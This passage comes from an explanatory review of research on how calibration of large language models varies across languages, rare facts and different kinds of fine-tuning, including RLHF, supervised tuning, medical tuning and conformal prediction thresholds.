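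The ECE results for individual languages fit the frequency explanation less well. Excluding English, Llama 3's average ECE on the exam questions was 23.8% for the eight high-resource languages and 23.0% for the six low-resource ones. German had an ECE of 25.8% and Yoruba only 8.2%. Llama 3 answered 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its low ECE there mainly reflects low confidence. ECE differed more by script, averaging 17.7% for the eight non-English languages written in the Latin alphabet and 31.2% for the six written in other scripts.

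The models also erred in different directions. Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English, whereas Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Llama 3 must still have been overconfident at least some of the time in Chinese, where its ECE was 41.9% and its accuracy was 23.1%. A model that is right 23.1% of the time can be underconfident by at most 23.1 points on average, so underconfidence alone can't explain that ECE.

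Comparing two generations of Qwen models gives some support to the idea that more varied pretraining helps calibration. The developers trained Qwen2.5 on text in 29 languages and Qwen3 on 119. Average ECE outside English was 5.5 points higher than in English for Qwen2.5, but only 1.6 points higher for Qwen3. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, and the two generations may differ in other ways.

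Part of the problem may arise in the model's final layers. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence at each layer and found that calibration in English improved up to the last layer, while in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. They suggest that training centred on English has adapted the final layers to English output. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) also found that final-layer calibration was worse in lower-resource languages.

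Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 "decision models", which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options. Companies use them to route requests or block harmful ones, often acting automatically when the probability passes a threshold. The table shows changes from English, in points, on matching questions:

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence |
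|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave only 90% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. Confidence also became worse at ranking answers, with AUROC in Tamil falling from 89.5 to 85.3 on a scale of 100.

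The effect depended on the task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the shift in language caused almost no loss of calibration. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On safety questions, such as whether a message is toxic, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

Du and colleagues assumed that the languages differ in their distance from the training data and did not measure it. The models they tested are also fine-tuned, and similarity to fine-tuning data can affect confidence too. Still, on the same Tamil questions, accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for models built on Qwen3.8 and only 4.0 for those built on Gemma 4. A language's difficulty evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

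One of their checks changed little except the wording. They gave the models the same questions in the same languages, translated either by people or by a language model. The models were more accurate on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons, with 87.1% against 81.2% on one benchmark. They were also less overconfident. Du and colleagues think machine translations stay closer to the English original. If so, unfamiliar phrasing accounts for some of the loss, although the human translations might also contain more ambiguities.

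Rarity does not explain every difference between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers were wrong when a model expressed strong certainty. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the languages tested, although Mandarin is not a rare language. In languages that are rare, even good calibration may be of little use. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found in *Truth in Contrast* that confidence only weakly separated true statements from false ones in lower-resource languages, whichever method they used to calculate it.

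### Rare facts and familiar wrong answers

Even within one language, some facts appear in the training data far more often than others. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's confidence does not fall in proportion to a fact's popularity. Confidence also varies with token frequency. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one model's average confidence was 0.68 for rare tokens and 0.88 for the most common ones. The paper did not compare these values with accuracy, so the lower confidence on rare tokens may be justified.

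Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined both the confidence and the accuracy of six models when asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They estimated how often the models had seen each name in pretraining by counting the language editions of Wikipedia with a page on it. To estimate how often the subject of a question and its answer had appeared together, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both.

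Their main finding is that even among wrong answers, confidence tended to be higher when the model's answer often appeared alongside the subject. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director, with high confidence because many articles mention the film and the producer together. For films, the rank correlation between confidence and co-occurrence among wrong answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across the models, after controlling for the popularity of the names. For songs it ranged from 0.14 to 0.66, and it was no weaker in larger models of the same family. For basketball players it was close to zero, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a birthplace.

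Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, but this varied by subject. When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. The pattern was reversed for film directors, with a median of 5 languages for the wrong directors it named and 21 for the correct ones.

A question can therefore be unfamiliar while a wrong answer to it is very familiar, and a single measure of distance between the test and training data would not capture this. Ni and colleagues tested whether confidence already reflects familiarity by training a small network to predict whether an answer was right. The network reached an AUROC of 0.840 using the model's confidence alone and 0.877 with the co-occurrence count added, while ECE barely changed, from 0.052 to 0.050. The counts therefore contained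 information about correctness that was not in the model's confidence. However, the evidence is correlational and covers only short factual questions. To show that frequency causes the misplaced confidence, researchers would need to train models on data in which they vary how often each fact appears.

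## What does fine-tuning do to calibration?

If researchers test a model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, any change in its calibration must come from the training. These tests usually show that instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes the model overconfident. When models are fine-tuned on a single task or subject, calibration improves in some studies and worsens in others, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

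### From pretrained model to assistant

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early example. It showed reliability diagrams for multiple-choice exam questions from before and after post-training (the SFT and RL that follow pretraining). The curve was close to the diagonal before post-training and noticeably further from it afterward.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models using MMLU, the set of general exam questions. They took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence and calculated ECE over all four options, not just the one the model chose. They also tested each tuned model with and without its chat format, because chat models often begin a reply with a word such as "Certainly" and the format might have been distorting the probabilities.

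| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration worsened in every model, with ECE rising by an average of 13.1 points from the tuning and another 2.7 from the chat format. Accuracy improved in every model, by an average of 3.7 points from the tuning. With the plain prompt, the increase in ECE ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model.

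The comparison measures the combined effect of everything done between the two published versions of each model, normally several stages of training on unreleased data, so it can't show which stage worsened calibration. In the Mistral lineage described earlier, only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, which suggests that the training objective is worth examining.

### Log loss and reward favour different levels of confidence

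Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on the other 30%. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected log loss is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

Suppose answer A is right in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, and the model gives A probability $q$. The expected log loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61 nats. At $q = 0.99$ it rises to 1.39 nats, because the loss is large whenever B is right. Training on log loss therefore pushes the model's confidence towards the true frequency.

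Now suppose that training pays a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. A model that gives A 70% of the time is right on 58% of the questions, while a model that always gives A is right on 70%. Always giving A is the sensible strategy for anyone whose score depends on right answers. But the probability of A is then 1, and it no longer tells a user that the answer is wrong three times in ten.

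RLHF softens this effect by subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, as described earlier. If the starting model gives A a probability of $p$, and the two answers earn expected rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$, setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

In the example, the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3 and the starting odds are 7 to 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the last term is 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55 and raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.99. With $\beta = 1$, the last term is 0.4 and the probability rises to 0.78, and any finite penalty would raise it above 0.70.

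The same formula applies to questions of other difficulties, again for a starting model that is perfectly calibrated:

| Chance that A is right | Confidence at β = 1 | Confidence at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |

Calibration gets worse in every row but the first, but the order of the rows stays the same, so in this idealised case someone who uses confidence only to decide which answers to check first would lose nothing. The argument also applies to DPO, which targets the same optimum without training a separate reward model. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and its rewards only approximate correctness, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the effect more than its size.

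The reward itself may worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right. They also cite work which found that optimising for human preferences concentrates probability on one answer and away from alternatives that might be correct.

SFT can produce overconfidence without a reward signal, even though it uses log loss. Log loss favours a confidence of 0.7 only if the model is trained on enough varied examples to learn that A is right 70% of the time. Several passes over a small dataset can instead push the probability of each training answer towards 1, as with the repeated leaflet.

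### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also prompted the models for their confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, a percentage, and a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". With all three, each of the six tuned models in its chat format had a higher ECE than its pretrained version. The pretrained models' percentages were already poorly calibrated, though, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52.

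They then showed a tuned model a question with a proposed answer, changing only whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with the true-or-false method, 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

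This is surprising, because chat models are known for agreeing with their users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. That can't be the whole explanation for the exam questions, where the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn one after another, including those it would never have chosen. Perhaps the assistants in the training examples rarely retract their answers. The prompts also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The experiment describes how tuned models behave, but it doesn't prove that tuning created the bias, because pretrained models have no chat turns to compare.

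### Supervised fine-tuning on a single task

Many developers tune an existing model on a few thousand examples of one task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how this affects 12 confidence scores that can be calculated from a model's probabilities. The researchers tuned six models, ranging from the small, older BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD reading questions, and GSM8K grade-school math problems. This gave 216 combinations of model, task and score, and they ran each one three times.

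The paper speaks of calibration throughout, but it measures ranking. Its measure, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), works by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking the average quality of those that remain:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under the curve of remaining quality. The oracle discards answers in order of their true quality, so a PRR of 1 means confidence ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The measure suits translation, where quality is a matter of degree and ECE is hard to apply. But like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the answers, so it can't detect overconfidence.

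By this measure, fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable and that nobody should reuse a confidence score after tuning without testing it again.

The advice is sound, but the even split partly reflects how the scores are defined. Several of them, such as entropy, rise when a model is less sure. The paper leaves their signs unchanged, so a fall in their PRR means the ranking improved, yet the headline count appears to treat every fall as a deterioration. For BART on the reading questions, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.63 and that of average token entropy fell by 0.64, which are improvements of about the same size. Average token probability does not have this sign problem, and it ranked answers better after tuning in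 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

Four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, where the four models' starting values are all zero, with no variation between runs. This would happen if the models got nothing right before tuning and so left no good answers to rank. The researchers recognise the more general problem that a model's output before tuning may not be a real attempt at the task, so they also compared the model after one pass over the training data with the finished model. In this second comparison, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those falls were significant. Most of the large changes evidently happen while the model is first learning what the task is.

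PRR still fluctuated during training, in one case dropping by 0.29 from one pass to the next. The best score for a given model and task could also change as training went on, and the number of training examples mattered too.

To compare changes in confidence with changes in quality, the researchers followed individual test answers from the end of the first pass to the end of training. They call a change relatively overconfident if confidence rose while quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. When confidence was measured by average token probability, five of the six models tended towards overconfidence. On SQuAD, 51% of Llama 3.1's answers became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. By contrast, 80% of the translations by Flan-T5, an older Google model, became relatively underconfident. Token probabilities tended to rise from one pass to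 the next whether or not the answers had improved, as we would expect from repeated training on single target answers.

Scores based on consistency showed the opposite tendency. To compute them, the researchers ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the outputs differed. On translation, 54% of BART's answers and 61% of Flan-T5's became relatively underconfident, while in most other cases confidence and quality moved together. This result may have the same sign problem, since the score rises as the outputs diverge. If the researchers did not reverse it, the answers counted as underconfident were those whose outputs became both more consistent and better, which is what a good confidence score should show.

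Confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to answer quality. The researchers looked at pairs of answers that confidence ranked correctly before a pass of training and incorrectly after it, even though the same answer was still better. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and GSM8K, between 80% and 99.9% of these errors involved an answer whose quality had not changed. One possible cause is similarity to the training set. BART's token probabilities were slightly higher for questions that resembled its training examples, on both tasks. Flan-T5 showed the effect on reading but not on mathematics, and neither model showed it on translation, so similarity explains only a little, at least in these two small models.

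In a final test, the researchers tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and used confidence to pick out the right answers. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases. Asked whether lightning can strike the same place twice, one model answered correctly with a confidence score of 0.39 before tuning and incorrectly with a score of 0.70 after. But confidence was not much use on these questions to begin with. After tuning, the AUROC of average token probability ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

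### Medical models

People might expect tuning a model on medical text to improve its calibration on medical questions. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model tuned on medical text. One task was to choose the correct definition of a term in a patient's record from five options. The other was to decide whether a word in such a record was medical jargon that an ordinary reader would not understand.

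The medical model scored lower than the general model on both tasks, with 74.1% against 76.1% on definitions and 53.1% against 58.8% on identifying jargon. The gap on definitions is small enough to be chance. On both tasks, it was also more overconfident, and its high-confidence answers were correct less often than the general model's.

The errors on the second task help explain this. The medical model got 368 cases wrong that the general model got right, and in all but one of them it mistook an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", for jargon. The general model got 197 cases wrong that the medical model got right, nearly all because it missed jargon. The medical model was more confident in these mistakes than the general model was. The average gap between the scores of the two possible answers was 3.04 for the medical model's mistakes and 1.64 for the general model's, which correspond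 to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

Keng and Sun also examined which parts of each network contributed to its answers. The most useful parts were largely the same in both networks, which suggests that medical tuning had not moved the knowledge elsewhere. It had instead given more weight to a few parts that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weights of these contributions, without retraining the network, raised the medical model's accuracy on the second task to 56.1%.

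These results don't prove that medical text causes overconfidence, because the two models differ in training method as well as subject matter. Keng and Sun report that they tried to train a properly controlled version but could not get a reliable one.

Comparisons of medical models that answer questions about images are even less controlled. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models for their confidence on 1,179 questions about medical images. The average ECE was 44% for LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, compared with 33% and 28% for two general models. They suggest that SFT on medical data may be the cause. However, the models have different origins, and the fourth, a medical model trained with RL, had the lowest ECE, at 26%. AUROC was between 49% and 56% for all four, so no model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong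 ones much better than chance.

The kind of medical training may affect how a model hedges more than the subject does. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three other language models judged the answers, partly on whether they made definite medical claims without a hedge such as "may" or "see your provider". On a severity scale from 0 to 5, these claims scored 0.20 higher in BioMistral and 0.26 higher in OpenBioLLM than in their general counterparts. The developers of both had continued pretraining on biomedical text. Med42, trained on clinical instructions and answers, showed no significant change.

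Doshi suggests that the first two models picked up the confident style of biomedical writing. This seems plausible, since journal articles rarely tell the reader to consult a doctor. But an unhedged claim can be correct, so the study measures tone, not calibration. OpenBioLLM and its counterpart also have different base models, and the three judges agreed poorly on what counted as an overconfident claim.

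### When fine-tuning makes a model less certain

Fine-tuning does not always sharpen a model's probabilities. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tuned seven models on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects, using only the number of the correct answer as the target. They then tested the models in six other languages, with 100 questions in each. For every model they measured the entropy of the four answer probabilities, which can be at most 2 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), and the average probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change across the six languages:

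| Model | Entropy (bits) | Probability of correct answer | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.34 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.63 | +0.23 | +22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.02 | 0.00 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.42 | −0.01 | +1.3 |

OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models started with low accuracy because the test required them to answer without reasoning first. Letting them reason, with no training, raised their accuracy about as much as tuning did, or more. Tuning had apparently taught them to give an answer they could already work out, and their probabilities became more concentrated on it. The models that already did well at the task had little to gain. Most became slightly less certain, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, became much less certain.

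Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe this as interference that blurred an already well-calibrated model. They did not measure ECE, though, and their figures suggest that the model was overconfident before tuning in at least one language. In Amharic, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct's entropy rose most, the average gap in probability between its two most likely answers shrank by 0.43, so it must have been at least 0.43 before tuning. With four options, the model's average confidence in its top answer was therefore at least 57%, yet it answered only 37% of the questions correctly. Some of the extra uncertainty was probably justified. Similarly, a fall in entropy does not prove overconfidence, since the GPT-OSS models became both more certain and far more accurate.

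### Conformal coverage

Many systems turn confidence into a rule, such as sending a case to a person whenever more than one answer remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a way of making such a rule with a guarantee attached. It gives a set of answers for each question, and chooses the sets so that they contain the right answer at a fixed rate, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice task it works as follows:

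1. Take some labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and record the negative log probability that it gives to each right answer.
2. Sort these scores and take the one about 90% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 examples, this is the 181st smallest.
3. For each new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Coverage is the share of questions whose set contains the right answer. The guarantee assumes that a new question comes from the same source as the 200 examples. The new question's score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 201 positions in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%.

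This argument holds even if the model is uncalibrated or poor, though a worse model produces larger sets. But the new question's score must come from the same model as the 200 scores, which is no longer true after fine-tuning.

*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) measured what happens when developers fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn and keep the old thresholds. The study put five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families through seven sequences of classification or multiple-choice tasks, and retested them on the earlier tasks after each stage. By the end of a sequence, the models had lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage but only 5.4 points of accuracy. In the most striking case, the coverage of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

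Methods that protect a model's accuracy did not prevent the loss of coverage. The researchers tried ten of them on Llama 3 8B with a sequence of mixed tasks. Mixing some earlier training examples back in reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but it reduced the loss of coverage only from 33.1 points to 22.8.

Stable accuracy can mean only that a model had little accuracy to lose. The paper's detailed example follows Pythia 1.4B, a small model, through six tasks. After training on film-review sentiment, its coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy there changed by only two points. But that accuracy had started at 30%, no better than guessing among MNLI's three possible answers. The prediction sets must usually have contained most of those answers to reach 0.87 coverage, whereas at 0.34 many of them may have contained only one or none.

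Using the same experiment, Shihab and colleagues asked what predicts the loss of coverage. For each task and stage of training, they measured how far the distribution of scores had moved, using the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). This distance explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%. The contrast supports their view that tuning can shift a model's probabilities substantially without changing its top answer. But a strong relationship between the distance and coverage loss was nearly guaranteed, because coverage loss is the gap between the two cumulative distributions at the old threshold, so it cannot exceed the largest gap.

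### An outdated threshold or a miscalibrated model?

Shihab and colleagues describe the models as becoming "confidently wrong", but coverage can collapse either because the threshold is out of date or because the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. The tablet example shows the difference.

On general text, "daily", "once" and "twice" follow 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. To reach 90% coverage with the starting model, the prediction set includes every token with a probability of at least 0.20, which means "daily" and "once". After tuning on the leaflets, the model gives "once" a probability of only 0.08, so the old threshold leaves only "daily" in the set. Accuracy is still 70%, but coverage drops from 90% to 70%. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 brings "once" back and restores 90% coverage. However, the model remains as overconfident as before, because it still gives "daily" a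 probability of 0.90 when "daily" is right only 70% of the time.

The old threshold can also fail when the model has improved. Suppose the test text really follows probabilities of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and fine-tuning moves the model from its starting distribution to exactly these values:

| | General text, model tuned too far | Text that matches the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before tuning | 90% | 94% |
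| Coverage after tuning, old threshold | 70% | 80% |
| Coverage after tuning, new threshold | 90% | 94% |
| Confidence in "daily" after tuning | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| How often "daily" is right | 70% | 80% |

In the second column, tuning has made the model perfectly calibrated, yet coverage still falls by 14 points until someone refits the threshold.

Shihab and colleagues compared several repairs on Llama 3 8B after the mixed sequence:

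| Repair | Coverage still missing (points) |
|---|---|
| None: keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescale confidence separately for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New threshold for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |
| New threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

A new threshold for each task recovered nearly all the coverage without retraining the model. With 50 examples per task, the shortfall was 4.8 points, so the method does not need much data. A single threshold for all tasks works less well because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so 98% on one task can offset 82% on another. Per-task thresholds require labelled examples for every task the developer still cares about, and the system has to identify which task each new question belongs to.

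Rescaling confidence is the only repair in the table that changes the probabilities directly. It uses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on each task, and it removed about two-thirds of the coverage loss. If the thresholds stayed the same during rescaling, the model had probably become overconfident, and this caused part of the collapse. During training, ECE in the Pythia example rose most on tasks with more possible answers, such as MNLI. But the paper doesn't report how much of the coverage loss each cause accounts for, or the average set sizes. Set size matters to anyone using the repaired system, because a model can reach 90% coverage by returning nearly every possible answer.

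## Is familiar or unfamiliar training data worse for reliability?

Unfamiliar facts seem to be worse for accuracy, and familiar facts worse for calibration. A model that memorizes unfamiliar facts during fine-tuning tends to lose some of the facts it could recall before. Training on familiar facts preserves accuracy but can make the model overconfident. The two research groups behind these findings measured different outcomes, in different formats and over very different lengths of training. Their findings look contradictory because both groups call their data "known" and "unknown".

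### How researchers decide what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced the test that most of this work uses. They took short factual questions, such as where a person was born, and asked a pretrained model each one with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

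| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | most likely answer right with some prompts | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | most likely answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | never right in 170 answers | 34% |

The test measures what a model can produce, which may differ from what its pretraining corpus contained. A fact that appeared once on an obscure web page could easily count as Unknown. The category is still a fairly dependable sign that a model can't produce the answer, since no fine-tuned model in the study answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

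### Familiar data and overconfidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same test to study calibration. They sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, and kept only the HighlyKnown ("known") and Unknown ones. From these they built six equal-sized training sets, with ratios of unknown to known questions from 5:0 to 0:5, and trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on each.

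Calibration was worst when all the training questions were known and best when none were. Replacing only one-fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. Accuracy followed no regular pattern. The calibration result also held on two datasets the model had not trained on, in three other models, and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

They attribute the difference to timing. With known data, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. Log loss makes this likely because it keeps pushing up the probability of answers that are already right. With unknown data, which models learn more slowly, accuracy and confidence rose together.

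The model trained on known data was also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. After 600 steps, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data. Its confidence averaged above 85% on both its right and its wrong answers.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern late in fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4% to 3.1%. These results support the idea that confidence can rise faster than accuracy, but they do not show that familiar data is the cause.

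How Wang and colleagues chose their data may be part of the cause. Suppose a calibrated model has 80% confidence in each of its answers to 100 questions, and 80 of them are right. If researchers train it only on those 80, the training answer always matches the model's own, so log loss is lowest at 100% confidence. On new questions of the same kind, the model would be 20 points overconfident. Training only on the other 20 would lower its confidence in its top answers. Training on all 100 would, on average, leave its confidence unchanged.

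In a multiple-choice test, a model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 160 samples, so the Unknown questions must mostly be ones on which the model firmly preferred a wrong answer. Correcting such mistakes would reduce overconfidence, especially in an instruction-tuned model, which is likely to be overconfident from the start.

If this selection effect is important, deleting known questions from an ordinary dataset should not reliably improve calibration, because the full dataset contains right and wrong answers in realistic proportions. Consistent with this, removing 25% of the known data improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved on both as the researchers removed known data. Wang and colleagues therefore kept all the data and designed a training method that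 restrains confidence only on known examples.

### Unfamiliar data and lost facts

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, on sets of 6,142 questions with varying shares of Unknown ones. Each run made 50 passes over the data, enough for the model to memorize every answer. They compared the model at the end of each run with the version that scored highest on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

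At that early point, the model had learned most of the Known answers (the first three categories combined) but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training set barely changed test accuracy at that stage. After 50 passes, the Unknown questions clearly reduced accuracy, and the reduction grew with their share of the data. Long training on Known questions alone did little damage, so the number of passes cannot fully explain the drop.

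The effect is easiest to see in the models that trained on a single category:

| Training questions | Accuracy on all test questions: early stop → 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions: early stop → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

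After memorizing only Unknown answers, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although it had consistently answered them correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations with respect to the model's existing knowledge.

Models trained on MaybeKnown questions did better overall than models trained on HighlyKnown questions, the most familiar group, because they improved on other MaybeKnown questions without getting worse on HighlyKnown ones. Wang and colleagues left this middle group, MaybeKnown, out of their ratio experiments, so neither study shows how training on it affects calibration.

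Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the results from every pass of every run:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers are how many Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.1% when the model has learned all the Known answers and a tenth of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all of both. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that fit may come from training time, since the model learns Unknown answers late in every run.

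Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning, in general, to give answers it has no basis for.

### What models learn from answers they don't know

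Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined that habit directly. Their idea is that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar questions without learning the individual answers. It only has to learn what the answers are usually like. The best such "blind guess" is the single distribution that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

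$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$. In SFT, the minimum is simply the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever it met an unfamiliar question later.

Experiments on Llama 2 7B tested the prediction by changing only the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to these questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

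The researchers repeated the test with open-ended trivia questions. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. For a third model, they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions. That model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often, so the effect depends on which questions carry the label.

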